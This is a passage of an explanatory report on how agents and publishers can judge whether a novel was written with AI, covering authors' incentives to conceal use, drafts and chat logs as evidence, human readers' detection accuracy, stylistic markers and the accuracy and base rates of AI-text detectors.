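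Detailed questions probably help dishonest authors a little by showing them what to hide. But an author prepared to lie would also have lied in answer to a vague question, and a specific lie is easier to disprove and harder to explain away as a misunderstanding. It also puts the publisher in a stronger position if it later has to argue that the author misled it.

### Why an author might hide the answer

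The novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, according to Entangled Text, the news page of a company that sells AI writing software. That is roughly one novel every two days. Hart advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI. This advice suits her business, since a scandal over one pen name would leave her with 20 others. A debut novelist with one name and one large contract has far more to lose from being caught.

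Even so, current practice in publishing gives that novelist a reason to keep quiet. Suppose she has had a model rewrite some paragraphs, and a publisher offers her $100,000. If she would certainly lose the deal by admitting it, and has a one-in-five chance of being caught if she doesn't, she can expect an average of $80,000 by staying silent and nothing by being honest. (The figures are invented, and they leave out her conscience and the damage to her career.) A publisher could change this by asking her to rewrite the paragraphs if she admits it, so that she keeps the $100,000 but has some more work to do. Agents who promise to drop anyone who admits to AI use may deter some authors from using it, but they will also hear fewer admissions.

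Disclosing AI use does not always ruin an author. In Fortune, Stoffel (2026) described winning a 2026 Benjamin Franklin Award, a prize from the Independent Book Publishers Association, for a memoir he openly wrote with AI. He wrote it as a joke to get cast on the television show *Survivor*, and on its first page he promises the reader that he will "lie, cheat, and steal". Using AI suited that joke, but a conventional crime novelist would probably struggle to turn the same admission into a selling point.

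Authors also complain that publishers use AI themselves while forbidding writers to use it. The A.V. Club's *Read This*, a summary of an October 2026 Wired feature, describes complaints from bestselling authors who spoke anonymously for fear of reprisals. One found invented quotations from their novel in the publisher's marketing copy and said the publisher "gaslit" them when they objected. Others suspected that publishers were using AI to make revisions, some of which did not make sense. Macmillan staff recalled a 2024 welcome party for NOA, a chatbot that the company encouraged them to use for tasks such as market research and emails, and later phased out. Macmillan is now trying to introduce Google's Gemini. Spokeswoman Kelly Collins told Wired that the company's leadership had not directed anyone to use Gemini "for any part of the publishing process".

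Hachette defends its own use of AI by saying that it is for "operational" tasks, not "creative" ones, though it admits the distinction can be difficult to draw. It counts short marketing text as operational. This is reasonable as far as the novel is concerned, since a machine-written advertisement does not change who wrote the book. That reasoning would not cover AI revisions to the manuscript. If an editor suggested wording that came from a model and the author accepted it, the publisher would have put AI-generated text in the finished book, and the author could later face questions about it. An author therefore has as much reason to ask her publisher about its AI use as the publisher has to ask about hers.

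### What records of the writing can show

An author may have reasons to conceal AI use, so an agent with serious doubts needs more than the author's answers. A novel usually takes months or years to write, and most writers leave behind abandoned openings, renamed characters and notes to themselves. erinniumata wants agents to ask for a history that shows a book "becoming itself over time rather than arriving finished". But honest writers often don't keep such a history, and it can be faked.

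An online document's version history is among the better records of how a book was written. Google Docs stores successive timestamped versions on Google's servers, so the author cannot backdate them. The history shows sentences begun and dropped and scenes moved as a chapter develops. If 3,000 polished words appear in an instant, the author pasted them in, though she may have written them in another program first. Someone who wanted to deceive could retype a model's chapter by hand or use a program that types at human speed, with pauses and mistakes, but this kind of typing tends to run straight from the first sentence to the last. A reviewer should therefore choose the chapters herself and look for changes that affect the story, such as a murder that moves from chapter 12 to chapter 4 and the repairs that follow.

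Dated drafts on the author's computer are weaker evidence. The computer takes the date from its clock, which the owner can set back, and copying a file to a new laptop may replace the original date. A draft that the author emailed to somebody at the time is much stronger evidence, because the recipient and the email provider also have copies. Many honest writers save over the same file for years and have only the last version.

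Having many drafts is weak evidence that an author wrote a book without AI. AI Apps for Authors, a website for writers who use AI tools, describes a technique called "kitbashing", which would leave a writer with plenty of drafts. The writer has a model produce several drafts of a scene, each with a different emphasis, such as structure or emotion, and assembles the best parts by hand. A model can also turn a finished chapter into a clumsier "early" version. O'Connor Mertens gave her agent eleven drafts and a notebook, and the agent still dropped her. A reviewer can check drafts against evidence from other people. For example, if a friend emailed to complain that the sister in draft three has no motive, and draft four gives her one, the author would have had trouble inventing the exchange afterwards without the friend's help.

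AI-related markers in a file's metadata may show that an AI tool handled the file, but not whether the tool wrote a chapter or only corrected or converted the file. The Montreal publisher Les Éditions du Boréal dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found such markers in some of his files, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). Boréal said that it could not establish exactly how AI had been used and that there might never be a definitive answer. By then, Orélien had stopped compiling evidence in his defence, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026).

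Handwritten notes are good evidence that the author thought about the book, but poor evidence of who wrote its sentences. Someone could plan a novel in a notebook and then have a model write it, or copy a model's outline into a notebook after the fact. Notes are more convincing if they contain ideas that appear in an early draft but that the author later dropped. Many novelists plan in their heads, so a lack of notes is weak evidence of AI use.

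Messages to friends are useful because another person has a copy, but they usually contain little evidence of who wrote the book. An author who used a model could also send "Finished chapter ten!", but a long exchange about why the narrator should not kill his cousin is harder to explain if a model supplied the plot. Screenshots are easy to fake, and WhatsApp exports conversations as plain text files that anyone can edit. WhatsApp cannot confirm what was written, because encryption prevents the company from reading messages. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the conversation on both the author's phone and the friend's. Messages may also be missing because people lose phones or set messages to delete automatically, sometimes long before anyone accuses them of anything.

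If an author admits to some AI use, the chatbot's logs are the most direct record of how much. They can show whether she asked about Texas highways or asked the chatbot to write a chapter. ChatGPT keeps a dated history that users can export, but they can also delete conversations or use a second account, so a log with no requests for prose doesn't prove that she never made any. It can still support a narrower claim, such as that she used this account only for research. Asking for the logs is intrusive because people tell chatbots about their health and marriages. An agent should let the author have an independent reviewer read them and report only on the book.

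Some tools record writing as it happens. Grammarly Authorship labels text according to whether the user typed it, pasted it or had AI generate it, and can replay the session. An author has to switch such a tool on before she starts, so it can't help someone accused over an old book. It also can't detect whether she is copying from a second screen. It is mainly useful to authors who expect to sell a book later and want to avoid an argument. Plagiarism Today gives similar advice, telling writers to work in a program that keeps a history, save their research, disclose any AI use however small, and back everything up. It says other people may not always believe the resulting evidence, but that having an answer is much better than having none.

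A conversation about the book is free and requires no files. An editor can ask what the author cut, which chapter gave the most trouble, and why a scene comes where it does. She can also give the author a note on one scene and read the revision. Someone who commissioned a novel from a model and barely read it would soon struggle. But someone who generated it and then worked on it for six months might do very well, and an honest but nervous author might forget why he moved a chapter two years ago. Falade's agents found him convincing in one conversation and lost faith in him after another, so their impressions were too unstable to settle the matter.

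How much missing records should count against an author depends on how often honest authors lack them. Suppose six in ten honest novelists could produce a detailed history, and one in ten who had a model write the book could fake one. An agent who starts with even odds should be about 86 percent confident that an author who produces a convincing history is honest (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)). If the author can't produce one, the agent's confidence should drop only to about 31 percent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9)). These rates are guesses, and fakes will get better. But as long as many honest writers keep poor records, good records should help an author more than missing ones hurt.

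### What Falade's records could prove

Falade says he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages. Together they could make a strong case, because it is much harder to fake drafts, notes and other people's messages that all agree than to fake any one of them. But he has publicly described them only in general terms, and their value depends on the details.

The value of the drafts as evidence depends mainly on where their time stamps came from. A reviewer could rely on dates recorded by a cloud service or an email provider, but dates from the author's own laptop would need separate confirmation. The date of the first draft would also help. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a substantial draft shown to have existed before then would nearly settle who invented the story and wrote that version. A reviewer would need to check drafts from 2025 or 2026 more closely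 for passages that were added all at once. The notes would be most useful if they contained abandoned ideas that also appear in the early drafts.

The WhatsApp messages could be the most useful of the three or the least. If he sent friends passages as he wrote them, or argued with them about the plot, their phones would hold dated copies that he does not control. If he only told them that the novel was going well, the messages would show that he was working on a book but little about how he wrote it.

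His use of the model for research is hard to check because it ran on his own computer. It did not need to send anything to an outside company, so no company is likely to hold a log of what he asked. Whether his computer kept one depends on the program he used and its settings, and he could have edited or deleted it. A log containing only questions about chemicals and cartels would support his account. If he has no log, the same is probably true of many honest users of such software.

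No agent, publisher, journalist or outside expert has publicly reported examining any of these records. His agents have not said whether they asked for the drafts, either during the submission or on 29 July, or whether he offered them. Both sides could have the records checked without going to court by agreeing on a reviewer, giving that person the original files instead of screenshots, and letting them speak to the friends who received the messages. A few weeks of this work would have cost a tiny fraction of the advance.

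## Judging a manuscript by reading it

The fourteen publishers bidding for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* did not have the drafts, so they could judge only the prose. How well editors can recognise AI writing affects whether the auction counts in Falade's favour and how much weight one editor's doubts deserve.

Readers can like AI prose, so liking a novel isn't evidence of who wrote it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), writers with graduate training and ordinary readers compared excerpts of up to 450 words without knowing which came from AI. Readers preferred excerpts from a model trained on copyrighted books to those by expert human writers.

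### An experiment with detective novels

The most relevant test of whether readers can spot AI writing used excerpts from crime novels. In *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) cut six Agatha Christie novels and six by Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite each excerpt, keeping the key details but changing the structure. For example, it changed Sayers's "One was a terrible crockery-smasher" to "One of them had a habit of breaking dishes". This is close to line rewriting, the use of AI that an author might most easily forget to mention.

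The researchers showed 119 people five pairs of excerpts. In each pair, a human had written one excerpt and a machine the other, and participants had 90 seconds to pick the machine's. They got 297 of 595 answers right, or 49.9 percent, about the same as guessing.

Simple software did far better. The researchers trained five classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort texts, using only the individual words and punctuation marks in each excerpt. The classifiers correctly sorted between 93 and 98 percent of excerpts outside the training set.

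The best classifier relied mostly on synonyms. GPT-4.1 tended to use "remarked", "entrance" and "exquisite" where Christie and Sayers used "said", "door" and "beautiful". The researchers estimated that its word choice was about 22 percent more varied than the novelists'. It also modernised "to-day", introduced American spellings and translated Poirot's "mon ami" into English. A single "remarked" gives a reader no reason for suspicion, but a program can weigh it together with dozens of other small clues. Even after the researchers removed 100 common words that the classifier relied on, it was still right about 88 percent of the time.

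Suvanto and colleagues did not describe their readers as editors, and only a few were native English speakers, though SmarterArticles took the experiment to show that people who read closely for a living do no better than chance. The readers also apparently all saw the same five pairs, so a different five could have given a different score. In an earlier experiment by two of the researchers, 19 people judged ten excerpts and were right 55 percent of the time.

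The excerpts were also very short. If a model overuses a phrase, say once every 1,000 words, only about one 100-word excerpt in ten will contain it, and nobody will see it repeated. In an 80,000-word novel it will appear about 80 times. But the readers knew that a machine had written exactly one excerpt in each pair, which gave them one advantage over an editor, who doesn't know whether any of her manuscripts are machine-written.

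The classifiers' success may not carry over to a modern manuscript either. American spelling is a clue in an imitation of Christie, but it would be normal in a thriller set in Houston. The researchers acknowledge that asking the model to reword a passage may have encouraged it to use synonyms. Their preliminary tests suggest that software can still easily detect the model's prose when it isn't rewording a passage, but they haven't confirmed this.

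### Readers who were nearly always right

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took 150 articles from American publications and had models write 150 more under the same headlines. Five people who often used chatbots for writing judged all 300. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when they took a machine-written article for a human one. They did just as well when a model had paraphrased the articles or tried to avoid the signs the readers said they looked for.

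Four people with little or no experience of writing with chatbots judged the first 60 articles. They caught 57 percent of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. One was a writer and another a copywriter and author, so working with prose for a living was not enough to make someone a reliable judge. They were still almost as confident as the five experts, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 on the same articles. An editor's confidence that she can recognize AI writing is therefore poor evidence that she can.

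Practice may explain much of the gap between the two studies, but Suvanto and colleagues did not report how often their readers used chatbots. Other studies also found that most people do little better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, cites experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Readers judging poetry were right 46.6 percent of the time and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent, though the study used GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT.

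Length and time probably matter too. The articles averaged about 700 words, and the experts spent five to eight minutes on each. Genre may also have helped, because news articles quote people, and the experts noticed that quotations invented by a model all sound alike.

Even among frequent chatbot users, the five experts were unusually good. Russell and colleagues found four of them by testing ten people who had professional writing or editing experience and often used chatbots. The other six failed. The individual experts were also less reliable than their majority vote. One mistook slang and contractions for signs of a human author and caught none of the 30 AI articles in the last round. Another caught 88 percent of the AI articles overall but wrongly flagged 12 percent of the human ones. If an editor with that record received 100 manuscripts, ten of them written by AI, she would correctly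 suspect about nine authors and wrongly suspect about eleven.

The evidence on fiction is much thinner. In a pilot, Russell and colleagues gave five people short stories from Reddit, mixed with AI stories on the same prompts. The four inexperienced readers identified 62.5 percent of the AI stories, and the reported averages imply that the experienced one identified about 97 percent. But the Reddit writers often typed in capitals or wrote "u" for "you", which made their stories easy to tell from the AI ones. A manuscript that an agent has prepared for auction contains no such clues. No published study appears to have tested editors on whole novels.

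A publisher with serious doubts could still try a panel of readers. The researchers paid about $2.82 for each reading of an article. At that rate, five people could each read an 80,000-word novel in 700-word pieces for a total of about $1,600. The publisher should first test the readers on a mix of chapters from novels published before ChatGPT and chapters it has generated with a model, and should not tell them which manuscript it suspects.

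### The habits that readers look for

Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, cites three complaints about Falade's prose from the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch: sentences built on "this, not that", off-kilter metaphors and a flat style. He objects that these are criticisms of the writing and that they fit many books by people. He is right, but these habits could still be much more common in machine prose. For most of the supposed signs of AI writing, nobody has measured the difference in novels.

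The best evidence concerns sentences of the form "not X, but Y". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a study in which Druck and colleagues compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 written by nine recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrasing about 12 times as often as the human writers. That count included related wording such as "rather than" and "does not". Fiction may also differ from web articles.

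People also have good reasons to write such sentences. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines when the construction is appropriate in Mandarin, as well as how often models use it. An editor can ask whether anyone would have believed the part that the sentence denies. "He was not dead, but drugged" corrects a mistake that a detective might make, while "It was not silence, but the memory of sound" denies something that no one would have assumed. Many empty corrections of the second kind are better grounds for suspicion than a raw count of the construction, though human authors write them too.

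Em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence, are the best-known sign of AI writing. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that most keyboards have no key for one, so a person often has to choose it deliberately, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. But word processors can insert em dashes automatically, and models differ greatly in how often they use them. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) found rates from zero per 1,000 words for Meta's Llama to 9.1 for GPT-4.1, even with instructions to avoid dashes.

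The way people interpret dashes has also changed. The experts in the 2025 study of news articles thought that AI avoided dashes and took them as evidence of a human author. A year later, Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) raised the concern that accusations in a dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize rested largely on dashes and syntax. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was using fewer dashes. An editor who learned the signs of AI writing from one model may therefore look for the wrong signs in text from the next.

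Groups of three are weaker evidence, because speechwriters and novelists have used them for centuries. Stock names can be better evidence. In the 2025 study, 63 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's included an Emily or a Sarah, though only one of the five experts noticed. A model would presumably use other names in a thriller about a man from Lagos, and an editor would have to know which ones it tends to use.

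Strange similes are hard to judge in crime fiction. One expert mocked an AI article in which penguins "stand on their own flippers", a botched idiom. But Raymond Chandler described a man in *Farewell, My Lovely* as "about as inconspicuous as a tarantula on a slice of angel food", and readers have admired the line since 1940. An editor would do better to ask the author what an odd image means and why it belongs in the scene.

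### The count reported for Falade's manuscript

SmarterArticles reports that detection software counted 18 "not X, but Y" constructions and 46 em dashes in Falade's text. It attributes the count to a report, which Falade says a journalist obtained by submitting the manuscript without his knowledge or consent. Plagiarism Today also mentions that he did not consent to such checks, but gives no figures. The report does not appear to be public, so the numbers rest on one blog's account. The blog does not give the length of the text the software examined, which makes the numbers almost impossible to interpret.

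| Length of text counted | Em dashes per 1,000 words | "Not X, but Y" sentences per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 words, a typical crime novel | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 20,000 words | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 words, perhaps two chapters | 9.2 | 3.6 |

If the software scanned a whole novel of 80,000 words, at 300 words a page, Falade used a dash about once every six pages. Much published fiction uses them more often. *Moby-Dick* has well over 1,000 in roughly 210,000 words, at least eight times Falade's rate. Suvanto and colleagues reprint a 100-word passage from Sayers that has two dashes, both where a speaker breaks off, and GPT-4.1's version also has two. There seems to be no published average for modern crime novels, and any comparison would have to allow for house style, since many British publishers use a shorter dash that a count of em dashes would miss.

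If the software read only 5,000 words, the dash rate would be about what Freeburg measured for GPT-4.1. That would be a reason to look more closely, but still within the range for human novelists who like dashes.

The length matters even more for the "not X, but Y" sentences. Eighteen in a whole novel is one every 15 pages, which few readers would notice. Eighteen in 5,000 words is more than one a page, which an editor could easily find irritating. The cadence of the prose is reportedly what made an editor first raise doubts. If the count covers the whole book, the editor must have been reacting to more than these 18 sentences.

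A low count of em dashes would not show that a person wrote the manuscript either. Llama used none in Freeburg's tests, and anyone can remove them from a novel in a minute with search and replace.

An average can also hide a single machine-written chapter. This matters because the agents, according to To Vima, were concerned that they could not verify that Falade had written the whole book. Suppose 40 of the 46 dashes fell in one 5,000-word chapter of an 80,000-word novel. That chapter would have 8 dashes per 1,000 words, and the rest of the novel would have 0.08. The chapter might contain pasted text, or it might be an argument in which the characters keep interrupting each other. An editor could find out which by reading the chapter and asking for its drafts.

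The fairest comparison would be with the manuscripts Falade says he kept from 2017. If he used the same constructions about as often then, the count would give very little reason to suspect him now.

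## Running a manuscript through detection software

An editor who suspects a manuscript can also run it through an AI detector, which estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. The best detectors now rarely flag human prose as AI-written. Their results are still easy to misread, because a detector scores passages and an agent or publisher has to judge a whole book and its author.

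### How detectors work

Older detectors measure how predictable each word is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, and a detector can use a model to do the same for a finished text. After "He put the gun on the", the model might give "table" a 20 percent chance and "piano" 0.1 percent. Models tend to choose likely words, so a passage with few surprises looks machine-written. Researchers call a passage's average surprise its perplexity, which would be 20 if each word had a 1 in 20 chance. GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on perplexity and on how much the surprise varies through the text, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that has tested several detectors. This method can mistake a person's writing for a model's if the person writes predictably, as novelists following a genre's formulas sometimes do.

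Pangram, the detector at the centre of several publishing disputes, is a neural network trained to tell human writing from AI writing. Its developers collect human texts and have models write a counterpart to each, matching its topic, length and style. Since both texts in a pair have the same subject, the network can't tell them apart just by learning which subjects models write about most. The developers also look for human texts that the network wrongly flags and use them in further training.

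This training makes the detector accurate but hard to question. In *Stylometric Summer?*, the philosophy blogger anotherpanacea points out that the network relies on features no person could name, and that a separate model adds the explanatory notes afterwards. If the reported count of 18 "not X, but Y" sentences in Falade's manuscript came from such notes, it may have had little effect on the detector's verdict.

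### What "78 percent AI" means

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, tested *Shy Girl* and found evidence that AI had generated 78 percent of it, Futurism reported. A figure like this is not the probability that the author used AI, and it may not be the share of the words that a model wrote.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Pangram to calculate a percentage for a whole novel. They removed the contents page, acknowledgements and author biography, then submitted each chapter separately. Pangram divided each chapter into windows, or stretches of text, and labelled each one. The percentage was the share of all windows with any label other than "Human Written". If an 80,000-word novel made 200 windows of 400 words, a score of 78 percent would mean that Pangram had flagged 156 of them. Spero may have calculated his figure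 differently.

The researchers' count includes windows that Pangram labels AI-assisted. A novel could therefore score 78 percent because its author wrote every sentence and then had a model rework most of the pages, or because a model generated three-quarters of the chapters. The number of windows with each label would help distinguish these cases, but it would not identify individual AI-written sentences, because Pangram, by its own account, cannot separate human from AI writing at that level.

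A very low percentage is also hard to interpret, because the software has many chances to make a mistake in a novel. Suppose it wrongly flags one human-written window in 1,000, and its errors are independent. The chance that it will flag at least one of 200 such windows is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent, so it would report some AI text in nearly one human-written novel in five. Random errors of this kind could not produce a score of 78 percent, but a detector that misjudged an author's style could, because it would repeat the mistake in window after window.

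### Accuracy in independent tests

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source detector. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, averaging 967 words. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote a counterpart to each passage. Jabarian and Imas reported no financial conflicts of interest.

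Pangram made no mistakes on the novels. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 200 of the human-written excerpts as AI, but the free, open-source detector flagged more than half.

However, the novels were probably a much easier test than a modern thriller would be. They came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and some excerpts had no full stops. As a result, the human excerpts averaged a school grade of 45 on a standard readability formula, while the AI versions averaged 8 to 10.

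Jabarian and Imas also gave the detectors an advantage. A detector scores a text, and the user chooses the cutoff above which it counts as AI. The researchers chose the cutoff that worked best for each detector on these same passages, genre by genre. When they tried a fixed cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3 and 2.7 percent of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai missed 37 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

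Epoch AI used more recent fiction and newer models. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022, a third of them by short-fiction authors. It had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write some passages from a simple prompt and others in imitation of a particular author. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, but Originality.ai flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages, or about 10 percent.

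| Errors on fiction | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human novel excerpts wrongly flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Human fiction passages wrongly flagged (Epoch AI) | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 |
| AI novel excerpts missed (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| AI fiction from a simple prompt missed (Epoch AI) | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 1 of 99 |
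| AI fiction imitating an author missed (Epoch AI) | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |

A detector that makes no errors on 165 passages could still have a false positive rate of nearly 2 percent. The rate could be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author and a detector may give similar results for passages by the same author.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reports the largest recent test. The detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents as AI and caught about 97 percent of the fully AI-generated ones. One of the twelve researchers works for Pangram, so the test is not fully independent.

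Desai and colleagues also found that general-purpose models have become good detectors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught the same share of AI texts and flagged one human document as AI. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified who had written the prose only 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy still depends heavily on the model.

These tests used passages or short documents, so they did not measure error rates for whole books. The risk of error is particularly high for very short extracts. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5 percent of human-written passages under 50 words, depending on the genre. An editor who submits one odd paragraph will get a less reliable answer than one who submits a chapter.

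Evidence from ordinary use is also encouraging. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT much. By 2025 it was flagging at least one essay from 56 percent of applicants. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software but has no other listed role in the study.

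Rewriting can lower detection, so a clean result does not prove that a person wrote a manuscript.

### The company's own figures

Pangram's own figures are even better. The Decoder reports in *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* that, by the company's account, Pangram 4 wrongly flags 0.0041 percent of human texts, about one in 24,000, and catches 99.66 percent of AI texts. The false positive rate comes from a million samples of English web text, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. That sample is large enough to make the estimate precise for web pages, but the rate for crime novels could differ.

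The company's website also gives different accuracy figures in different places. eesel AI's *Pangram 4* found 99.98 percent, "99.9%+" and "over 99%", along with a false positive rate of one in 10,000. These figures may describe different tests or versions, so an agent quoting one should find out which test or version it refers to.

Requarth writes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that he used to think detectors were useful only for estimating AI use across large groups of texts. He has changed his mind, but still advises readers to treat the companies' error rates with caution in real use. The independent tests support his change of mind, because they found Pangram very accurate, and also his caution, because a test with a few hundred fiction passages is too small to confirm an error rate of one in 24,000.

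### Human prose that a model has corrected

Detectors are less reliable when a model revises a person's writing, as is common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to modify the user's own text.

If a novelist writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each sentence has a clear author. But if the model paraphrases her whole chapter, every sentence combines its wording with her ideas, and nobody can sensibly attribute the words to just one of them. Older detectors could only classify such a chapter as human or AI, and they often classified it as AI.

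Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for Pangram, built a detector called EditLens to estimate how much a model has changed a text. They collected human texts from before ChatGPT and had models edit them using 303 instructions, from fixing mistakes to making a passage more descriptive. They measured how much each edited version differed from its original and trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited version alone. EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 percent accuracy. Pangram makes far fewer errors when it only has to separate human texts from fully generated ones.

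The labels users see cover a wide range of behaviour. Pangram's "light AI assistance" includes spelling corrections, grammar fixes and translation, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. "Moderate" assistance can mean that a model rewrote larger sections or added details. An author who used a model to fix her commas and one who used it to translate her novel could therefore get the same label, though Amazon requires only the second to report using AI.

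AI editing is also harder to recognise from general features of style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appeared about 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. But a single "notably" in a novel doesn't prove that AI edited it, because the author could easily have written the word herself.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as AI-edited. Desai and colleagues used benchmarks that include texts in which a model changed only about 2 percent of the words, and classed all of them as AI prose. Pangram applies its label only after the changes pass a threshold. The researchers therefore left such texts out of Pangram's score, so its 97 percent catch rate does not measure how well it recognises a novel that a model has polished.

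### How often a flag is right

A publisher looking at a flagged manuscript wants to know the chance that AI wrote it. The detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written manuscripts it wrongly flags, is not enough to work this out, because the chance also depends on the base rate, the share of all comparable manuscripts, flagged or not, that are AI-generated.

Suppose publishers receive 2,000 manuscripts, 100 of them generated by AI, and a detector catches 95 of those. Even with a false positive rate of only 1 percent, it also flags 19 of the 1,900 human manuscripts. Of the 114 flagged manuscripts, 95, or 83 percent, are AI-generated, and the other 19 are by honest authors who are now under suspicion.

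With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the detector would flag 95 human manuscripts as well as the 95 AI ones, so only half its flags would be correct. With a rate of 0.1 percent, it would flag about two human manuscripts, and 98 percent of its flags would be correct. The next table shows the results for other base rates, assuming the detector catches 95 percent of AI manuscripts.

| Share of manuscripts that are AI-generated | Flags that are right at a 0.1% false positive rate | At 1% | At 5% |
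|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 16% |
| 5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 96% | 83% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Pangram's developers used this argument against a competitor, Originality.ai, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). In their tests, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.24 percent of human texts. Since people still wrote most documents, they argued, most of the documents it flagged would be written by humans.

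### How common AI-generated novels are

Nobody knows what share of the novels that agents send to publishers contain AI writing. The best data on fiction come from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a group led from Stony Brook University. They tested 14,419 novels self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, chosen at random within each genre after excluding those with almost no sales. Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20 percent of the books, some of the text in another 17 percent, and none in 63 percent.

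The 20 percent figure depends partly on the cutoff. Counting every book with more than 10 percent flagged text would have raised the share to 25 percent, while a 50 percent cutoff would have lowered it to 15 percent. The choice of books matters too. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel put the share at about half of the books published in 2025, using a sample of more than 333,000 e-books, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. They judged books from 1,000-word previews instead of the full text.

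The rate is probably lower among agented novels. A self-publisher can profit from volume, and the most prolific authors in the Stony Brook data released dozens of books a year. An agent takes on a few authors and reads their work first. Even readers seem to filter out some AI text, since heavily flagged books made up only 10 percent of the top 5 percent by early sales. But anyone can send an agent a novel, as Falade's unsolicited submission shows, and a model makes it easier to produce another one to send. The rate could therefore be high among submissions even if it is low among the novels that reach auction.

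Using the Stony Brook figure to interpret a Pangram result is also partly circular, because Pangram produced the figure. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* points out that estimates of how common AI books are depend on detectors whose accuracy varies with how the text was produced. Suppose Pangram flags 20 percent of novels and catches 95 percent of the AI-heavy ones. If it also flags 1 percent of the others, the true share of AI-heavy novels is about 20 percent. If it flags 5 percent, the true share is about 17 percent, because (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.167.

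Early sales data provide a partial check on whether Pangram mistakes human fiction for AI writing. In the first months of 2023, when few people could have written and published a novel with ChatGPT, heavily flagged books had almost no share of sales. If Pangram often mistook self-published human fiction for AI, it would have flagged plenty of those books too. This check would miss errors that arose later because people's writing changed, for example if novelists picked up habits from the AI prose they read.

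### Testing a book that someone already suspects

An editor had already raised doubts about Falade's book, which can make a flag more convincing than it would be for a random manuscript from a pile of 2,000. The difference depends on how good the editor is at spotting AI writing.

Isley and colleagues' study of admissions essays gives a rough idea of how much a reader's suspicion raises the odds that a text is AI-generated. Five admissions officers rated essays, about half of which were probably AI-generated. GPTZero classed as AI 68 percent of the essays that the officers thought more likely AI than human, so their suspicion roughly doubled the odds, from 1 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

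If AI wrote 5 percent of submitted novels and an editor's suspicion roughly doubles the odds, the chance that AI wrote a suspected novel is still only about 10 percent. If a detector that catches 95 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones also flags the novel, the chance rises to about 91 percent, compared with 83 percent from the flag alone.

However, this calculation assumes that the editor's and the detector's errors are independent, and they may be reacting to the same prose. Some human authors write in a way that both mistake for AI writing. If the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of the human manuscripts that editors find suspicious, instead of 1 percent, the chance that AI wrote a flagged novel drops to about 51 percent. This error rate is the one that matters most in a case like Falade's, but no published test seems to have measured it.

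The source of the suspicion also matters. If a rival started a rumour without reading the book, as Falade suspects happened to him, the rumour doesn't make AI writing any more likely than the base rate, so a flag from the software is no stronger evidence than it would be for any other manuscript.

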